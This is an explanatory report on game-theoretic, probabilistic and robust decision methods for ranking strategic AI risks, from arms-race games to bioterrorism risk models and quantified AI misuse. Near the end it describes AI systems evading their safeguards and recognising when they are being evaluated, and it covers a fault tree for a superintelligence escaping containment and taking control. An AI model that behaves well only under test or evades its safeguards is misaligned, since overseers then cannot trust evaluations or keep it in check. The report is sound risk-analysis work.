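# Game-theoretic and robust decision models for ranking strategic AI risks

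## Strategic AI risk and the concepts needed to model it

Strategic AI risks are dangers from artificial intelligence whose size depends on how several parties respond to one another. In a race between two states to build the most capable AI, for example, each state's speed depends on what it expects the other to do, and an accident caused by haste could harm both. A faulty medical chatbot is not a strategic risk in this sense, because it harms its users regardless of what foreign governments do.

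Researchers apply game theory and robust decision analysis to this situation. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Robust decision analysis is a set of techniques for finding policies that do tolerably well under many assumptions about the future. Both began outside AI. Game theory became famous through nuclear strategy, and analysts have mostly used robust methods for problems such as water supply, energy and coastal protection.

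### The problem a government faces

A government with a fixed budget and few staff who understand AI might have to weigh three dangers. Someone might misuse an AI system to make a biological or cyber weapon. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues aims they never intended. Competition over AI might also destabilise relations between great powers and lead to war. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat all three as costs that two rival countries would share if either rushed toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

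The obvious first step is to rank the dangers by size. That is hard enough, since they differ in kind, as *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) stresses. It also answers a different question from the one the budget raises. Suppose the government puts the expected damage from loss of control at 100 units and from misuse at 20. Its spare money would cut the loss-of-control figure by one percent, which saves 1 unit, or cut the misuse figure in half, which saves 10. Loss of control is the bigger hazard and misuse is the better purchase. A ranking of hazards and a ranking of policies can therefore point in opposite directions, and a very large risk may be one that nothing affordable reduces. (The order could flip next year if someone finds a cheap safeguard, which is a reason to keep funding research on the big hazard anyway.)

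Strategic AI risks also differ from natural hazards such as floods because opponents react to protective measures. A rival state may well speed up because its neighbour has slowed down, or look for another supplier because its neighbour has cut off exports. Successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep technology from competitors, as Abraham and colleagues note. What such a measure achieves depends on how the competitor responds, so the 10 units in the example are worth having only if they remain after everyone else has responded.

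### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

To work out those moves, game theorists describe a situation in terms of a few parts. The players are those who make the choices, such as two states or two companies. A strategy is a plan that a player can follow, which in the simplest games is a single move. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A strategy is dominant if it gives its player the best payoff whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

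Nash proved that every game with a finite number of moves has at least one equilibrium if players can choose between moves at random. Some games have several equilibria, and the theory alone does not determine which one will occur.

Writing on AI races relies mostly on two small games. The numbers here come from *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Nobel Prize's background paper for that year's economics award. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

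Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Coordination game:

| | Column chooses peace | Column chooses war |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses peace | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row chooses war | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first game takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each can confess or stay silent. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the accomplice does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent. The payoffs in the table follow the same logic. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is dominant for each player, so in the only equilibrium both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

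Any payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma if a lone defector gets the most, then each of two cooperators, then each of two defectors, and a lone cooperator gets the least. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player only has to know their own payoffs, because a dominant move is best no matter what the other player is thinking.

In the coordination game, mutual peace pays each player 4, more than the 3 that a lone attacker gets, so peace is now the best reply to peace. War is still the best reply to war, which gives the game two equilibria in which neither side acts at random. Both players prefer the peaceful one. Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, thought rational players who knew each other's payoffs would most likely reach it, though not all game theorists agree. He also thought a little nervousness could prevent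 this. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other is about to.

In models of AI competition, cooperating usually means accepting slower progress to lower the risk, and defecting means racing to develop AI as fast as possible, sacrificing safety. Researchers disagree about which of the two tables fits. In the RAND model, the answer depends on whether the reward for getting there first exceeds the shared harm from haste.

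### Expected utility

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. Take each outcome that an option might lead to, multiply its utility (a number for how good it is) by its probability, and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50 percent chance of $100, a 20 percent chance of $200 and a 30 percent chance of $300. If utility equals dollars, its expected utility is 50 + 40 + 90 = 180.

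Most outcomes that governments care about are not sums of money, so their utilities are usually derived by comparing the outcomes with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. The scale applies only to that traveller, and someone else's 0.75 may represent a much stronger or weaker feeling. Likewise, in the tables above, a 3 for one country can't be compared directly with a 3 for its rival, so adding the two to find the best result for the world requires a further assumption about how much each country's gains count.

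Expected utility also brings out what separates the two games. Let q be the probability, in one player's mind, that the other will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma:

- cooperating is worth 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- defecting is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1

Defecting wins by exactly 1 at every value of q, so no amount of trust helps. In the coordination game:

- peace is worth 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q
- war is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2

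Here peace is the better choice once q exceeds two-thirds, but the threshold depends on the payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* presents a version of this game under another common name, the Stag Hunt. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 2. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice once q exceeds one half.

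This difference matters a lot for policy. An inspection scheme that only raises each side's confidence in the other from 50 to 80 percent would waste money in the prisoner's dilemma, but would move both sides from war to peace in the coordination game above.

### When nobody has the probabilities

These calculations all require probabilities, which are sometimes available. A car insurer, for example, can estimate them from decades of claims. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. RAND uses the term for problems such as coastal planning, where people disagree about how actions lead to consequences.

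Advanced AI fits the description well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons: there is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the systems, and developers have no full blueprint of how a system works, because its inner structure comes from training rather than part-by-part design. Observing a system in the laboratory gives only limited assurance about how it will behave elsewhere. Rivalry adds another difficulty, because the chance of a war or a reckless race depends partly on decisions that others have yet to make.

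The missing probability can determine whether a safety programme is worth funding. Suppose a programme costs 1 unit and halves the probability p of a disaster that would cost 1,000. It saves 500p on average, so it pays for itself if p is above one in 500. If one group of experts puts p at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 10, the programme returns a twentieth of its cost by the first estimate and fifty times its cost by the second. The government can apply the formula to either estimate but cannot use it to choose between them.

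Defenders of expected utility reply that probabilities need not come from records. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory, probabilities are degrees of belief. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules chooses as if they had a definite probability for every event. Defenders therefore argue that a government that acts at all might as well write down its probabilities and check whether they are sensible. This argument has some merit, and writing the numbers down is often useful. But the theory needs one exact probability for each event, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to it. A government's advisers may also disagree, some estimating the probability at one in 10,000 and others at one in 10, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

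### From nuclear strategy to AI

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations of game theory in a 1944 book, and its main centres for two decades after the war were Princeton and RAND, according to Marchionatti (2024), in *The Development of the Theory of Games at Princeton*. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times to see whether people would settle on the Nash equilibrium. The pair did not defect throughout. Nash read a draft of the results and replied that they left open what would be rational in a single round. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. He often gets credit for the name too, but the earliest printed use reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In 1960, Schelling's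 *The Strategy of Conflict* applied game-theoretic thinking to the nuclear arms race, emphasizing the interests that enemies share.

Engineers, meanwhile, were studying accidents, which involve no opponent. They analyzed nuclear reactors with event trees, diagrams that branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. American officials later extended the technique to bioterrorism, where an attacker chooses some of the branches. Touzet and colleagues adapt event trees and related tools to advanced AI systems, while *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies game-theoretic models of nuclear conflict to AI competition between the United States and China. Its single-round version is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both.

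### Predicting responses and choosing without predictions

The history of nuclear deterrence gives reason for caution about such models. Von Neumann modeled the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Attacking was the dominant strategy, so he concluded that the only defensible policy was to attack immediately. Field (2014) recounts this history in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* and concludes that formal game theory offers little guidance on deterrence if players care only about themselves, because it then prescribes a war that never happened.

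A milder reading is that von Neumann used the wrong payoff table. The Nobel Prize paper describes a standoff in which war is the worst outcome for both countries, even worse than giving way. If one of them can bind itself in advance to mobilise whenever the other does, neither mobilises. Field does not think this saves the theory, and holds that deterrence works only because real people are not the strictly self-interested players it assumes. The dispute matters a good deal to theorists but less to someone who has to choose a policy, since a wrong theory of behaviour and a wrong payoff table both produce a confident forecast that fails.

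Game-theoretic and robust methods therefore serve different purposes. Games predict how a rival will respond, so they are good for exposing plans that would work only if the rival did not respond, and for showing which beliefs or payoffs would have to change before the rival behaved differently. Robust methods are for making decisions when such predictions cannot be trusted. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, policy advice that starts from a forecast can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, offer Robust Decision Making, a computer-aided procedure from RAND, as an alternative to planning around a best-estimate future.

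Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prioritize measures that would avert a strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, such as a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it.

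The methods can also be used in sequence. In the coordination game above, a rival keeps the peace if it believes the chance that the other side will do so is above two-thirds. If intelligence services cannot tell whether the rival's estimate is nearer 0.5 or 0.8, the government still has to act, and it makes sense to look for a policy that would be acceptable in either case.

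## Scoring risks by probability and harm

The usual way to rank dangers is to estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Engineers turned this into a formal procedure, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks accidents or attacks into chains of events and combines their probabilities and consequences. When American officials applied PRA to bioterrorism, risk analysts disagreed about whether it still works when an adversary chooses how to attack. Much of that argument applies to AI.

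### Scenarios and trees

In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence. Risk analysts have built on the definition ever since, as Ezell, Bennett and colleagues recount in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Analysts often reduce an assessment's list of triplets to one number, the expected harm, calculated in the same way as expected utility. This number is convenient, but it hides the difference between likely small harms and unlikely large ones. A one-in-ten chance of 10 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, though few governments would treat them alike.

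Analysts draw trees to find the scenarios and their probabilities. An event tree works forward from something going wrong. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks about once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and when it fails, the containment building leaks one time in 10. Multiplying these figures gives a radiation release about once in a million years of operation. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the one in 10 is the chance of a leak after the pipe has broken and emergency cooling has failed.

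A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes. If a reactor has two emergency pumps and needs only one, cooling fails only if both pumps do, so the analyst joins the two pump failures with an AND gate. If each pump fails one time in 10, independently of the other, both fail one time in 100. If the reactor needs both pumps, one failure is enough, so the analyst uses an OR gate, and the chance that cooling fails is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. Both calculations assume that the pumps fail independently. If they share a power supply that fails one time in 20, the chance of losing both is at least one in 20, five times the figure from the AND gate.

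According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both trees was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study put the chance of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) reports that about 90 organisations and individuals sent in some 1,800 pages of comments on the study's draft. The core-melt estimate changed only from 6 in 100,000 to 5, but the estimate of delayed cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft had used a wrong figure for how long caesium stays in the environment. The draft had also not quantified the risk of large electrical fires, such as the one at the Browns Ferry plant, though adding them made little difference to the total.

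Probabilistic risk assessment had problems even with reactors, but more data and more critics could reduce them, because a pump's failure rate doesn't depend on what analysts publish about it.

### Ranking 28 biological agents

For terrorism, analysts commonly shorten PRA to three factors:

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

P(A), the threat, is the probability of an attack. P(S|A), the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if it takes place. C is the consequence of a successful attack, in deaths or money. With a 1 percent chance of an attack in a given year, a 20 percent chance of success and 10,000 deaths, the risk is 20 expected deaths a year. Ezell and colleagues say most analysts agree that P(A) is the hardest factor to estimate.

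In 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security considered three methods and chose one based mainly on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Its first assessment, in 2006, covered 28 biological agents. Experts assigned probabilities to the branches of a long event tree, including those that represented the terrorists' own decisions. The tree's first stage was how often a terrorist group would start an attack, and its sixteenth covered repeat attacks. The department then sorted the agents into groups by risk, intending the ranking to guide spending on biodefence.

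The department also asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the work. The council's committee reported in 2008 that the work contained mathematical and statistical mistakes, and that the model of how disease spreads needed data nobody had for many of the agents. It also found that the experts had supplied probability distributions over probabilities, when a single average would have given the same answer. The department had published only relative risks, without the scale behind them, so readers could not tell how many people the top-ranked agent threatened.

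A better team could have fixed those flaws, but the committee's central objection was more fundamental. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch what the United States defends and look for what it has left undefended. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against the top-ranked agent, a terrorist group can switch to another, so acting on the ranking can make it out of date. The committee accepted probability theory but wanted the department to add models that compute the terrorists' choice. It unanimously called for an improved assessment and advised against using the existing one for decisions until the department had corrected it.

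Ezell and colleagues thought this went too far. In their view, an attack probability expresses a belief about what a terrorist might do, and it is better to state that belief as a number than in words. They cite a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

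Ezell and colleagues also answered the objection that attackers adapt. Analysts can estimate attack probabilities given present defences, then estimate them again when the defences change. If airliners get protection against shoulder-fired missiles, for example, analysts should lower their estimate of the probability of a missile attack. Ezell and colleagues saw no fundamental difference between this and conditioning on the state of a machine. They added, reasonably, that nobody can be sure whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so a model in which the attacker always responds perfectly also has problems. They advised showing officials the old and new estimates together.

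### An attacker who does research

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that PRA can misdirect a defender because the attacker may know things the analysts do not. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker might avoid the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as unlikely to work, and so choose the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely would then never happen. Another attacker, with no idea what would work, might copy whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even one drawn at random.

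Secrecy would prevent both problems, but it would not help in Brown and Cox's main example. In that example, both sides know that attack A has a 0.3 chance of success and attack B has a 0.6 chance. The attacker can carry out only one and cares only about success. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000.

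An ordinary PRA reasons that B is likelier to succeed, so the attacker will choose B, and the defender should put everything into B. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, but can learn nothing new about A. With probability 0.6 the research shows that B works, and the attacker goes ahead and succeeds. With probability 0.4 it shows that B would fail, and the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 0.3 of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

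- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- defending lightly against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives, even though B is still the more likely target. The experts had the success rates exactly right, but they mistakenly based their prediction of the attacker's choice on their own information, when the attacker would have more.

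How much research the attacker can do therefore matters. If it could only shift B's chance to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B would look better whatever the research showed, and defending only against B would be right after all. The value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning something before choosing, would be zero for the attacker, because no finding could change the choice. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out for certain about both attacks, and who picks A if both would work. Their numbers give these expected deaths:

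| Defence | No useful research | Attacker learns whether B works | Attacker learns about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Only against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know what research is possible cannot say which column applies. The probabilities of attacks A and B could be 0 and 1, 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.42. Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for the probabilities that the defender cannot rule out. (At one point they list 1 instead of 0 for attack A, which does not match their own pairs.) They recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the set, which here means splitting the defence.

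Let a and b be the probabilities of a successful attack by A and by B. Defending only against B saves 900,000b lives and splitting saves 800,000(a + b), so splitting is better whenever a is more than one-eighth of b. In the middle column a is 0.12 and b is 0.6, so a is one-fifth of b. The defender can have only rough estimates of both probabilities and still be sure that a is more than one-eighth of b.

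In the example, being able to research both attacks raises expected deaths, and it raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.6, when the attacker can learn nothing useful, to 0.72. This makes Brown and Cox's conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest in this case doubtful. They reason that only an attacker who can research both attacks might find that neither would work and give up. That possibility does lower the chance of an attempt from 1 to 0.72, but every attempt then succeeds.

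Past data can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, type B attacks are easier for every attacker, but the overall record makes type A look like the greater threat, because 46 percent of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11 percent of type B. The attacker knows that elite teams carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary members nearly all of the type B ones. Elite teams succeeded in 50 percent of their type A attacks and 91 percent of their type B attacks, while ordinary members succeeded in 5 and 10 percent. If the government strengthens its defences against type A and pushes attackers toward type B, it roughly doubles their success rate.

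Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim.

The general claim is right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. The formula's arithmetic is also still correct. An analyst who knew that the attacker could research B would enter probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two attacks, raise B's success rate to 1, and get the right answer. But to find those inputs, the analyst has to work out the attacker's decision, which is what the National Research Council had asked for. Reassessing the probabilities, as Ezell and colleagues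 proposed, works if the analysts know what the attacker can learn. Otherwise they may have no warning that their estimate is wrong.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

The first attempts to carry these tools to advanced AI used the trees without the numbers. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe in which an AI far more intelligent than humans takes control from them. Six conditions, joined by AND gates, must all hold:

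- an AI can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself;
- someone builds a "seed" AI capable of starting that process;
- containment fails, so that the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

With AND gates, blocking any one condition prevents the catastrophe, so the tree also shows where to intervene. Barrett and Baum added possible interventions, such as review boards for risky research. They gave no probabilities because many of the values were so uncertain. That uncertainty can change the result greatly, since six independent conditions give a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe if each has a probability of 0.5, but 53 percent if each has a probability of 0.9.

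The six conditions are also not independent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that nothing could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage. If he is right, the last condition always holds once containment has failed, and giving it a probability of 0.5 would wrongly halve the estimate. Further down the tree, Barrett and Baum labelled some gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether one failed safety measure would be enough to make an AI's goals unsafe. With two independent measures that each fail half the time, the probability of unsafe goals is 75 percent if one failure is enough and 25 percent if both must fail.

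The tree reflects the debates of its time, which centred on an AI that improves itself into superintelligence. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a more general method for present-day systems. They start from the problem mentioned earlier, that these systems lack a part-by-part design. An engineer can split a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but cannot do the same with a neural network. They compare the task, for traditional assessors, to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

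A list of "aspects" replaces the parts list. These aspects are the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from each aspect to possible harms, and backward from harms to the conditions that would make them possible. They place each path in broad bands for likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

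Broad probability bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures, but they don't always settle a decision. The safety programme described earlier is worth its price only if the chance of disaster is above one in 500. Even a careful assessor who places that chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100 cannot say whether to fund the programme.

### Putting numbers on misuse

Researchers have gone furthest with numbers on the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. In the most detailed attempt so far, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each multiplies four factors:

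expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) is the product of the probabilities of each step in an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, with each probability conditional on the previous step succeeding. If AI raised the number of attackers by 20 percent, attempts per attacker by 10 percent, the success rate by 50 percent and damage per successful attack by 10 percent, expected damage would more than double because the factors multiply (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.5 × 1.1 ≈ 2.2).

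To estimate such changes, the team asked experts what an attacker could do with an AI that had reached a given score on two tests of hacking skill. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for just one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight models, the team used a language model to simulate five experts.

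On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight models, their results are too low.

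AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The two exceptions were espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder these attackers. However, their ranges were also narrower than those of the baseline estimates, which cut off the high end and lowered the average, so part of the apparent drop may come from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. "Current" AI in their study means the systems of October 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

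A lot of this harm would happen without AI, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) subtracts the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, for each route an attacker could take. Two estimates of biological risk use the same comparison. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps many more science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. The yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, with no such deaths in nearly all years.

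In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two sources define the event differently, but in both estimates AI multiplies the risk by five or more.

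No one can check such figures against a record of AI catastrophes, since there isn't one. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out two other weaknesses. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections properly is a lot of work, because ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated. Most models also describe a typical attack on a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders both keep changing what they do. Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about using models to compare policies. Two models can produce very different estimates of total damage but the same answer about which safeguard reduces it most, which is mainly what a government with a fixed budget needs to know.

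Adaptation can change that order too. Murray and colleagues hope their models will help defenders find and concentrate on the steps where AI helps attackers most. Attackers who notice this may change their methods, as in Brown and Cox's examples. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggested that a very profitable attack might attract many more attackers, and that victims losing too much money might improve their defences. Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their first models, reasoning that attackers tend to adopt AI faster, but say the models could be extended to include those reactions.

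### Component failures and adapting opponents

One rough way to sort AI hazards is by whether the probability of harm would change if whoever or whatever causes it learned of the estimate. It would not change for hardware faults, coding errors and power cuts. Fault trees suit these hazards, which resemble the failure of a pump. Barrett and Baum's tree puts them in a branch called "implementation failure", separate from "adversary failure", which covers sabotage by a rogue team member, a rival project or another AI.

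The same safeguard may have to stop both accidental requests and deliberate attempts to get around it. Suppose a filter lets through 1 percent of dangerous requests. Someone who asks once by accident has a 1 percent chance of getting through, but someone who keeps rewording the request has a 63 percent chance within 100 tries, even without learning anything from the refusals. Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states is therefore a problem involving an opponent, even if individual safeguards look reliable in testing.

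Loss of control is harder to classify because it can happen without an opponent, and sometimes without a distinct failure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers one method for finding unsafe commands in how people and machines control a system, and another for finding hazards that build up gradually from small variations in everyday work. Fault trees describe these gradual hazards poorly.

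In other scenarios the adapting opponent is the AI itself, which evades its safeguards. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores several risk factors from a model's behaviour and multiplies them. In simulated tests the scores had a correlation of 0.57 with loss-of-control risk. This result is encouraging, but the score measures how close a system is to dangerous conditions, so it can't be used as a probability in the formula. The score also depends on the system behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that models may recognise when they are being evaluated. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, a reassuring score is worthless, much as the experts' ranking fails once Brown and Cox's attacker has read it.

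Competition between states is the clearest example of a risk that is hard to score with a fixed probability. An analyst can assign a probability of 0.4 in an event tree to a rival cutting corners on safety, but no test could establish that figure, and it may no longer apply once the analyst's government slows or speeds up its own programme.

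## Predicting an opponent's choice

An analyst can use what a terrorist group wants and what it can see to try to calculate the probability that it will pick a given target. The National Research Council's committee had asked for calculations of this kind, and there are two main ways to do them. A defender-attacker-defender model usually assumes that the opponent picks whatever does the most damage. In adversarial risk analysis (ARA), one party models its opponent's uncertain goals and beliefs to get a probability for each possible attack.

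### Defend, attack, respond

In a defender-attacker-defender model, a government first invests in protection, such as a vaccine stockpile. An attacker sees the investment and picks the best target that remains. The government then responds with what it has bought, for example by handing out the vaccine. If L(d, a, r) is the expected loss from defence d, attack a and response r, the government wants the defence that solves

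min over d of [ max over a of ( min over r of L(d, a, r) ) ]

The analyst works backwards, first finding the response that limits the loss most for each combination of defence and attack. The analyst then finds the attack that does the most damage to each defence despite that response, and finally the defence that makes this worst attack least harmful.

Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, built a model for bioterrorism and tested it on made-up data. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, they concluded that treating the attacker's decision as a chance event, as an event tree does, can change how risks rank and may also underestimate them. They wanted to change only how the attacker's decision is modeled, and to keep probabilistic risk assessment for the attacker's capabilities, the targets' weaknesses and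 the consequences.

*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008), an appendix to the committee's report, gives a small example of how both errors can arise. A government with a budget of 3 can buy programme 1, which costs 2, or programme 2, which costs 3. The table gives the expected damage from three attacks before any response.

| Defence | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z |
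|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Programme 1 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Programme 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

After an attack, programme 1 lets the government reduce the damage from X by 1. Programme 2 lets it reduce the damage from Y by 2, reduce the damage from Y and Z by 1 each, or split its effort between these two responses.

Brown and colleagues refuse on principle to give the attacks fixed probabilities. If experts did put them at 0.1 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.3 for Z, programme 1 would leave expected damage of 0.1 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.0. Programme 2, with the whole response aimed at Y, would leave 0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3. An event tree would rank programme 1 higher, and programme 1 is also cheaper.

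An attacker who can see programme 1 uses X and causes damage of 9, half as much again as the event tree predicted. Under programme 2, an attacker who expects the whole response to go to Y can use Z and cause 7. If the government splits its response evenly, Y and Z both cause 6.5 and the attacker can do no better. Programme 2 is now clearly the better purchase. (The government has to split its response because Brown and colleagues assume it cannot tell exactly which attack is under way. If it could, the worst case would fall to 6.)

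Intelligence agencies can also use the calculation to identify which attacks to watch for, and officials can repeat it for different budgets to see how much protection extra money buys. But it assumes that the attacker wants the outcome the defender fears most and knows how to achieve it. Brown and colleagues present their results as a cautious upper bound, which is reasonable for a vaccine stockpile, but a government that plans this way against every danger may spend a lot defending against attacks that nobody wants to make.

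### How ARA works

ARA replaces the worst-case attacker with a range of possible attackers. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, compare it to asking for a raise. An employee first works out what the boss values, and a wrong idea of the boss usually leads to disappointment. When the opponent can see the defence before acting, the steps are:

1. The defender writes down probability distributions for what the opponent keeps private, mainly how much the opponent values each outcome and how likely the opponent thinks each attack is to succeed.
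2. A computer draws one set of values and beliefs from these distributions, which describes one possible opponent.
3. For a given defence, the computer finds the attack with the highest expected utility for that opponent.
4. It repeats this for thousands of possible opponents and counts how many choose each attack.
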